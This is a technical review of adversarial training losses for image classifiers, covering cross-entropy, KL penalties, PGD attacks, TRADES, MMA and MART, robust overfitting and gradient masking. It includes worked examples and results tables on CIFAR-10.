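# Misclassification-aware losses for adversarial training

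## Background: adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making neural network classifiers hard to fool. A classifier sorts inputs, most often images, into a fixed set of classes. An attacker can often make it misclassify an image that it would otherwise classify correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice, and such changes are easy to compute. Adversarial training applies this attack during training, so the network learns from altered images paired with their correct labels.

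Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an example. The version of adversarial training that became standard after 2017 weights every example equally. Researchers later asked whether examples that the network misclassifies even unaltered need different treatment, and designed losses that weight each example by how likely the network is to misclassify it. The best known is MART, from 2020. To judge these losses, readers need some familiarity with their components, the attack that generates the altered images, and the tests of robustness, several of which have proved too easy to pass.

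### Logits, cross-entropy and KL divergence

For an input x, the network computes one score per class. These scores z_1, …, z_K are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes, the logits (1.946, 0.693, 0) become the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the first class is the true label y, the true-class probability p_y is 0.7. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and it is negative when the model misclassifies the input. Here it is 1.946 − 0.693 = 1.253.

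Cross-entropy (CE) is the usual loss for classifiers:

CE = −log p_y

The logarithm is natural. Cross-entropy is zero when the true class gets all the probability, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. It depends only on p_y, so if the first class is the true one, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) have the same cross-entropy.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities p and q:

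KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Here p is the network's output on the original image x and q is its output on the altered image x̂, so KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)) measures how much the alteration changes the network's output. The formula does not use the label y. Several losses add this divergence to cross-entropy as a penalty, called the KL term, multiplied by a trade-off parameter λ that sets its weight.

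Swapping p and q generally changes the result, and papers order them differently even for the same loss. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) puts the altered image's output first, while *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) puts the original's output first.

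### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

An image as it stands in the dataset is a natural example. The attacker may replace it with any point of the ε-ball around it. In most of this literature the ball uses the ℓ∞ norm, which means simply that no pixel value may move by more than ε. An adversarial example is a point x̂ in that ball that the attacker picks to raise the network's loss. (Some papers keep the term for attacks that succeed in changing the answer.)

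Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form as a problem with two nested parts:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max over x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x̂, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters so that even this highest loss becomes small. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images the training program first runs the attack, then treats the resulting x̂ as fixed inputs and takes an ordinary training step on them. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but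 Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so an approximation has to do. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point in the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
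3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: reset any pixel that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step, K times in all.

The formula for one step is x̂ ← proj(x̂ + α · sign(∇CE(x̂, y))). For example, if ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel with value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and a higher value raises the loss, the pixel goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps. Ten is now more common, which lets a pixel travel 20 levels and so reach either edge of its 16-level range from any start. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*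 that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence is experimental and does not prove this. Silva and Najafirad (2020) point out in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* that an attack only yields a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training cannot guarantee that no successful alteration exists.

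### Natural and robust accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The ε-ball includes the original image x, so an image the network already misclassifies counts as wrong under both measures, and true robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Of these, 10,000 are set aside for testing. The usual limit is ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, though a few papers use the slightly smaller 0.031.

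Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The main CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a natural accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty (PGD-20). These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has to query the network or work on a substitute. The network's accuracy was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy. Only the lowest of these figures is a useful guide to how the network would fare against a determined attacker.

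On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on natural CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack at 8/255. The top entry in April 2026, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 93.68% on natural images and 73.71% under attack, and used 300 million synthetic training images. The highest achievable accuracy under attack may be below 100%. In a small study with volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people classify only about 90% of strongly attacked images correctly, because some alterations leave a picture that no longer fits its label.

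Robust networks also tend to have lower natural accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design, and found that the robust networks' natural accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. A loss function can therefore appear better simply by trading some natural accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse, so any comparison should include both.

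### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary networks tend to keep improving on test images, or at least not get worse, however long they train, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks can fall. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on adversarial versions of the training images continued to drop. They named this effect robust overfitting. Robust accuracy also fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and, at a smaller ε, by 22.8 points on the much larger ImageNet.

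They recommended early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy. Choosing that version on the test images would leak information from the test set, so they used 1,000 held-out training images instead. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the best version chosen using the test set itself. None of the other remedies they tried beat early stopping by itself. Cutout, for instance, which masks part of each training image, ended at 51.2%.

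This finding complicates every comparison between losses. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES, a newer loss with a KL term. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 could therefore have come from the choice of when to stop training. Gowal and colleagues later applied early stopping to both methods, tested them with stronger attacks, and found TRADES ahead, 51.9% to 50.8%. Losses typically differ by about one point, while stopping at the wrong time can lower accuracy by eight points.

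The problem persists. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is severe at the customary perturbation bound of 8/255 and much weaker at 2/255.

The training curves in that 2025 paper show the same pattern that Rice and colleagues saw, with robust accuracy rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode, and lists memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly as one of the factors identified in earlier studies. If that is right, the hardest examples may contribute to the overfitting, and a loss that gives them extra weight could make it worse.

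### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robustness tests can also mislead because of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist, so the network looks more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

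Athalye and colleagues also described warning signs of masking: a single-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, raising ε does not make the attack more successful, or an attack with no limit on ε does not always succeed. These checks remain in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its new method is free of masking partly on the grounds that its black-box test is weaker than its white-box tests.

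Cross-entropy can cause masking because its gradient with respect to the true-class logit is proportional to 1 − p_y, which shrinks as the true-class probability nears one. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change its prediction for any image. But for the earlier example logits (1.946, 0.693, 0), it lowers 1 − p_y from 0.3 to about 10⁻⁵⁴, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

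Their answer to such failures was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio: minus the logit margin, divided by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. For the logits above this is −1.253/1.946 = −0.644, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time, which on CIFAR-10 covers all nine.
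- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the ball.
- Square Attack is a black-box method. It searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. On the network with the oversized logits, APGD-CE alone left an accuracy of 79.7%, and all four attacks together lowered it to 40.2%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Plain adversarial training fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, while another defence fell from 60.6% to 36.6%, which reversed their ranking.

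Masking can also arise by accident. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% against ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another scored higher against PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for most of the difference. Anyone comparing the two networks by PGD alone would have chosen the one that was about half as accurate under AutoAttack.

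Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. RobustBench lists one network whose accuracy is 75.3% under AutoAttack but fell to 73.1% when researchers adapted an attack to its design. Bunzel uses the higher figure and calls this network the most robust of all, but it ranks second on the lower figure.

### Three worked examples

Three invented images, each with three possible classes, illustrate how the losses behave. The true class is always listed first. Image A is safe because the network classifies it correctly before and after the attack. The network classifies image B correctly before the attack but incorrectly afterwards. Image C is a misclassified example, which in this literature means that the network mislabels the natural, unaltered image.

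| | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(x), natural | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| p(x̂), adversarial | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) |
| CE on x | 0.051 | 0.357 | 1.609 |
| CE on x̂ | 0.163 | 0.916 | 2.303 |
| KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)) | 0.051 | 0.208 | 0.072 |
| Logit margin on x | 3.46 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Logit margin on x̂ | 2.14 | −0.22 | −2.14 |

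On these three images natural accuracy is two in three and robust accuracy one in three.

Plain adversarial training minimises the average of the losses in the fourth row, weighting each image equally. Even so, C supplies about two thirds of the total loss, and the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the true-class logit, 1 − p_y(x̂), is 0.15 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.90 for C. Cross-entropy on adversarial examples therefore already gives more influence to the images that the network gets wrong.

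The KL term ranks the images differently, since C has a far higher cross-entropy than B but only about a third of its KL divergence. For B, the fall in the true-class probability from 0.7 to 0.4 contributes 0.392, and the rise of the second class subtracts 0.183. For C, the true-class probability halves, but it contributes only 0.139 because it was already low. The rise of the wrong class from 0.7 to 0.85 subtracts 0.136, and most of what remains comes from the third class. The attack has mainly raised the network's confidence in an answer that was already wrong. With the direction of the divergence reversed, C would have the smallest value of the three, at 0.061 against 0.072 for A and 0.234 for B.

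Unlike C, an image that the network misclassifies by a narrow margin can have a large KL term, because its predicted probabilities can change a lot under attack. But the KL term measures this change without using the label, so a KL penalty alone does not single out misclassified examples. A loss meant to do so must also include the true-class probability.

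## 2018–2019: losses that treat every example alike, and a first exception

Most losses from 2018 and 2019 applied one formula to every training example, whether or not the network classified it correctly. The starting point was Mądry and colleagues' loss, the cross-entropy on adversarial examples, which does not depend on the network's output on the natural image. Logit pairing and TRADES added a penalty for the difference between the natural and adversarial outputs. MMA was the first loss to handle misclassified examples separately.

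### Logit pairing

Adversarial training teaches a network to give x and x̂ the same label. It does not teach that x̂ is closer to x than to other images of the same class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to supply this information by penalising the squared difference between the two sets of logits:

CE(p(x), y) + CE(p(x̂), y) + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x̂)‖²

On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, against 3.9% for the same training without the penalty. Each attack took at most ten steps and was targeted, meaning it tried to force one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are easier to withstand than attacks that accept any wrong class.

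In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran targeted PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the network released with the code. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with the 27.9% reported earlier. The penalty had made the loss surface around some images bumpier, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues replied that the 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released.

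In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks and also tested two variants from the original paper that take less computation and need no adversarial examples. One of these, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 70.6% against PGD with the usual settings to 5.0% against PGD with more and larger steps and 10,000 random restarts.

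Adversarial logit pairing held up better, but its benefit was small and uneven. On CIFAR-10, at twice the usual ε, it raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were adversarial. When all the training images were adversarial, robust accuracy went from 6.7% to 6.4%, a negligible difference on 1,000 test images.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust risk

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) also compared the two outputs in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, but they derived their penalty by decomposing the error. Their method, TRADES, won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

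Let F(x) be the class the network chooses. The robust risk R_rob is the probability that at least one point x′ in the ε-ball around x has F(x′) ≠ y. Because the ball contains x, this can happen in two ways, which exclude each other:

- The network already misclassifies x, so F(x) ≠ y. The probability of this is the natural risk, R_nat.
- The network classifies x correctly, but F(x′) ≠ y for some other x′ in the ball. The probability of this is the boundary risk, R_bdy.

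Therefore:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

Of the three worked examples, C contributes to the natural risk, B to the boundary risk and A to neither. The natural and boundary risks are each one third, so the robust risk is two thirds.

Lowering one part can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example where inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural risk, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust risk is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural risk of 50%, and its robust risk is the same because no attack can change its answer.

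Training cannot minimise these risks directly, because counts of errors have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace the natural risk with cross-entropy on the natural image. For the boundary risk, they first drop the condition that the network classifies x correctly, which leaves the probability that an attack can change the network's answer, right or wrong. This probability is at least as large as the boundary risk, so adding it to the natural risk still gives an upper bound on the robust risk. They then replace the probability with a smooth penalty.

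They proved the bound for problems with two classes and showed that it is tight for some data distributions. The version for more classes, which everyone uses, is a heuristic extension:

CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂))

Dropping the condition affects misclassified examples, which the boundary risk excludes but the KL term covers in full. With two classes, an attack that changes a wrong answer makes it right, and the penalty discourages this change too. The exact decomposition would justify a KL term for A and B but not for C.

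### An attack without labels

TRADES also changes the attack used in training. PGD maximizes the KL term instead of the cross-entropy, so it searches for any large change in the output and does not use the label. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at x, so the gradient there is also zero. The search therefore starts from x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took ten steps of 0.007, with ε = 0.031.

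Because neither the KL term nor its attack needs a label, the term can also use unlabelled images.

Gowal and colleagues tested how much the choice of attack matters. They kept the TRADES loss but generated x̂ with the usual cross-entropy attack. Robust accuracy rose from 51.9% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 alone, but fell from 59.5% to 59.0% when they added 500,000 unlabelled images. The reverse swap, plain adversarial training with the KL attack, had a clearer effect. It lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points and raised natural accuracy by 3.4 points, which suggests that the KL attack produces weaker adversarial examples for that loss.

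### What the trade-off parameter does

The table gives the loss on the three worked examples.

| Loss | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE on x̂ | 0.16 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.04 |

At λ = 6, B's natural cross-entropy is 0.36 and its KL term is 6 × 0.208 = 1.25, while C's are 1.61 and 0.43. C's share of the total loss is 72% at λ = 1 but only 51% at λ = 6, and above λ ≈ 9.2 B has the larger loss. TRADES uses the same formula for every example, but raising λ shifts weight from misclassified examples towards those whose output changes most under attack.

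Zhang and colleagues write the multiplier of the KL term as 1/λ, so their λ is the reciprocal of the λ in this report. Many later papers call the multiplier β. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several multipliers up to 5. *SOAR* (2020), a paper on a different regularisation method, extended the range to 15 with its own training set-up. All figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

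| λ | Natural, Zhang and colleagues | Robust, Zhang and colleagues | Natural, *SOAR* | Robust, *SOAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 84.6 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 83.7 | 35.3 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 | 80.2 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 78.4 | 44.4 |
| 9 | – | – | 75.6 | 45.4 |
| 15 | – | – | 72.8 | 44.8 |

As λ increases, robust accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, while natural accuracy keeps falling. Raising λ beyond about 9 lowers natural accuracy without improving robust accuracy. The size of the drop also depends on the task. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that natural accuracy fell by only 0.25 points between λ = 0.1 and λ = 5.

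For their main experiments they used λ = 1 and λ = 6. On a larger network, λ = 1 gave 88.6% natural and 49.1% robust accuracy, and λ = 6 gave 84.9% and 56.6%. λ = 6 became the convention for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026) still uses it because of the original recommendation. Some researchers vary λ during training instead. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) starts with small values, which favour natural accuracy, and increases them later.

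TRADES scored 56.6% and the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0% in the same comparison, but most of this gap disappeared when researchers trained both methods under the same conditions. Gowal and colleagues found a difference of about one point. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained each method three times and measured 54.3% for TRADES and 54.0% for plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. TRADES had lower natural accuracy, 85.9% against 87.0%.

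Details outside the loss can matter as much as the loss itself. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) changed only TRADES's weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), from 0.0002 to 0.0005. With a score of 54.4%, this returned TRADES to the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time among methods without extra training data.

### Overestimated robustness at low λ

TRADES resembles logit pairing, which researchers had abandoned because of gradient masking, but nobody checked TRADES for the same fault until Li and colleagues did in 2024. They ran TRADES twice on CIFAR-100 with λ = 3 and different seeds. In one run, accuracy was 28.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack.

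To find out how often this happens, they trained a small network ten times at each of several settings, using a different seed each time. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points, which is a sign of gradient masking. The table shows how many of the ten runs were unstable at each setting. The batch size is the number of images per training step, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

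| Batch size | Learning rate | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, every run was unstable. At λ = 3, instability depended on the other settings and was more likely with small batches and high learning rates. At λ = 6, it was rare. These runs kept the learning rate constant, but all three runs at λ = 1 were still unstable when the learning rate was cut twice during training, as is usual practice. Those three runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

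Li and colleagues trace the problem to the opposition between the attack, which is meant to increase the divergence between the two outputs, and the training step, which is meant to reduce it. A network can keep the divergence low by becoming robust, but also by developing a loss surface so jagged that the attack fails to find the points where the outputs differ. In an unstable run that they followed closely, accuracy on the adversarial training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on the natural ones. When the trouble began, the gradient of the KL term spiked while the gradient of the cross-entropy stayed steady. This account does not obviously explain why a smaller weight on the KL term should make masking more common.

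Some runs recovered without help after one unusually large training step, and Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. After each epoch they measure how far the attack is from converging, and if it is too far, they add random noise to the images in the next ten batches. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from an average of 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in ordinary runs.

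The finding casts little doubt on CIFAR-10 results at λ = 6, where none of six runs was unstable. At λ = 1, only one of six was unstable. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which used λ = 1 on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, reports 49.3% accuracy under PGD-20 and 46.6% under AutoAttack, which is an ordinary gap. Results on datasets with more classes need more care, especially where a paper tunes λ by PGD accuracy alone, because masking can make a low λ look best.

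### MMA: a separate rule for misclassified examples

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, questioned using the same ε for every image. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, trains the network to increase each image's distance d(x) to the decision boundary. This distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify x. It is a distance between images, unlike the logit margin, which is a difference between scores.

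For a misclassified example d(x) is already zero, and a small change in the network's parameters normally leaves it at zero. There is no gradient that would increase it, so the method needs another rule for these examples. The loss on one example is:

- CE(p(x), y) if the network misclassifies x
- ⅓ CE(p(x), y) + ⅔ CE(p(x̂), y) if the network classifies x correctly and d(x) is below a limit d_max
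- ⅓ CE(p(x), y) if the network classifies x correctly and d(x) has reached d_max

A misclassified example therefore gets no adversarial training until the network classifies its natural version correctly. In 2020, MART replaced this hard switch with a soft weight based on the true-class probability.

In the second case x̂ lies at the boundary, at a distance specific to the example. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, pushes the boundary away from x. Finding that point exactly is too hard, so they approximate it:

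1. Run PGD with the ε stored for this example from its last appearance in training.
2. If the attack succeeds, search back along the line towards x for the boundary. If it fails, search further out in the same direction.
3. Use the point found as x̂ and store its distance as the example's new ε.

The search uses a smoothed boundary, where the true class has probability ½ and all the other classes together have the other ½. The cross-entropy at x̂ is therefore log 2, or 0.693, for every correctly classified example. The loss is 1.61 for C and ⅓ × 0.357 + ⅔ × 0.693 = 0.58 for B. For A it is 0.48, or 0.02 if A has reached d_max.

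As a correctly classified example approaches the boundary, d(x) shrinks to zero and x̂ moves towards x, so the second formula gradually turns into the first. The loss does jump at d_max, where its adversarial part drops out.

Natural cross-entropy was added to the second and third cases because, without it, the loss surface became so flat that PGD had trouble finding good adversarial examples.

Ding and colleagues also explain that when a fixed ε is larger than d(x), training lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, which can leave the boundary where it is or even move it closer to x. They tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images. At the end of ordinary adversarial training, 37.8% of the images were still within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 from the boundary, compared with 20.4% for MMA. Fixed-ε training at ε = 24/255 gave a natural accuracy of 10.9%, about the level of guessing among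 ten classes, while MMA with a limit of 32/255 gave 84.4%.

Their main test on CIFAR-10 used 320 PGD attacks per image, ten computed on the network itself and the rest transferred from 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed. The figures are percentages.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
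| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES, published network | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

At the usual bound of 8/255, MMA with the larger limit was only 0.7 points better than plain adversarial training and 5.7 points worse than TRADES. Its advantage over plain adversarial training appeared under larger alterations. A black-box attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which is some evidence against masking. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training their own, so differences in training may account for part of the gap between MMA and TRADES.

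MMA differs from plain adversarial training by using only natural cross-entropy on misclassified examples and adapting ε to each correctly classified example. Comparing the two methods cannot separate the effects of these changes, so the comparison left open whether misclassified examples need special treatment.

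## 2020: experiments on misclassified training examples

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether misclassified examples need special treatment. They changed how a network trains on one group of images at a time, either misclassified examples or an equal number of correctly classified ones, and compared the effects. The results led them to modify the robust risk and then to develop MART (misclassification aware adversarial training).

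### The premise: what counts as an adversarial example

Wang and colleagues define an adversarial example as a point x̂ near x that the network misclassifies even though it classifies x correctly. If the network misclassifies x, no nearby point can meet this definition, so they call adversarial examples of misclassified inputs "undefined". Adversarial training still attacks every image in a batch, including those the network misclassifies.

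They take the definition from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which is less strict. Its formula requires only that x̂ lies within ε of x and that the network misclassifies x̂. A footnote adds that papers often also require the network to classify x correctly, but that this varies, and some papers require only that x̂ and x get different answers. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that it had no standard definition. He preferred one in which the attacker intends to cause a mistake but may fail.

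Image C from the worked examples shows how much the definitions differ. The network gives it the same wrong answer before and after the attack. Its altered version is an adversarial example under Carlini and colleagues' formula, but not under a definition that requires the answer to change. Wang and colleagues treat it as undefined.

The min-max objective does not depend on this choice, because the ball around C has a point of highest loss, like the balls around A and B. But the attack moves a misclassified input away from the decision boundary instead of towards it. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A3T* with a linear classifier whose boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Suppose that the classifier labels points above the line +1 and that ε is 0.1. The attack moves a correctly classified point with true label +1 from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.4), across the boundary.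 It moves a misclassified point with the same true label from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.3), further from the boundary. Altinisik and colleagues argue that such points are needlessly hard to learn and contribute to overfitting. Their method attacks the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which pushes a misclassified input towards the boundary.

### Two subsets of equal size

Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They first trained an eight-layer convolutional network by ordinary adversarial training, using ten PGD steps of 2/255. The trained network classified 87% of the natural training images correctly. They used the other 13%, about 6,500 of the 50,000 images, as the misclassified subset and an equal number of correctly classified images as the comparison subset.

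They then retrained the same network several times, each time changing the treatment of one subset and keeping the ordinary procedure for all other images. They measured robust accuracy on the test images under white-box PGD-20, with steps of 0.8/255. Each subset has 6,500 images, so the comparison controls for the number of images treated differently.

| Change in training | Effect on robust accuracy when applied to the misclassified subset | Effect when applied to the correctly classified subset |
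|---|---|---|
| No attack, natural images only | Large drop | Slight change |
| One-step attack instead of PGD | Almost none | Tends to fall |
| KL term added to the loss | Clear rise | Smaller rise |

The entries describe the results in words because Wang and colleagues published them only as training curves, which makes the size of each effect hard to judge. They also report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

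### Leaving examples unperturbed

In the first intervention, the network trained on unperturbed images from one subset and adversarial versions of all the others. Robust accuracy fell sharply when the subset consisted of misclassified images, but hardly changed when it consisted of correctly classified ones.

Unlike a removed image, an unperturbed image x still affects training. Its cross-entropy loss pushes the network to give x its label but doesn't constrain the network's predictions at other points in the ball. Fitting a hard image this way could bend the decision boundary close around it, which would harm robustness more than removing the image.

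Wang and colleagues do not distinguish between the two when they interpret the result. They cite earlier work as showing that removing a small proportion of training examples does not reduce robustness, and conclude that this apparently does not hold for misclassified examples, although their experiment did not remove any examples. The work they cite, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019), compared training sets of 1,000 to 27,000 images with the full set. On versions of MNIST, robust accuracy levelled off at 27,000 images, but on versions of CIFAR-10 it kept rising up to the full set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, that removing hard examples improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

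Another complication is that the subsets were fixed in advance, based on the first network's answers. The retrained network may have learned to classify many of the "misclassified" images correctly, but they would still have received no attack for the rest of training. MMA skips the attack on an example only while the network misclassifies it. With limits of 20/255 and 32/255, MMA was slightly more robust than plain adversarial training in Ding and colleagues' tests at 8/255, so a method can skip the attack on currently misclassified examples without a large loss of robustness.

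Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, choosing which images to attack by whether the current network classified them correctly. They used a larger network, ResNet-18, and trained it with one-step attacks. Attacking only the correctly classified images made training steadier but gave lower robust accuracy than attacking all images. The lower accuracy agrees with the direction of Wang and colleagues' result. Attacking only the misclassified images gave even worse robustness, but that run left most of the training set unperturbed, so it is weak evidence about the value of the misclassified examples themselves.

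### Weakening the attack

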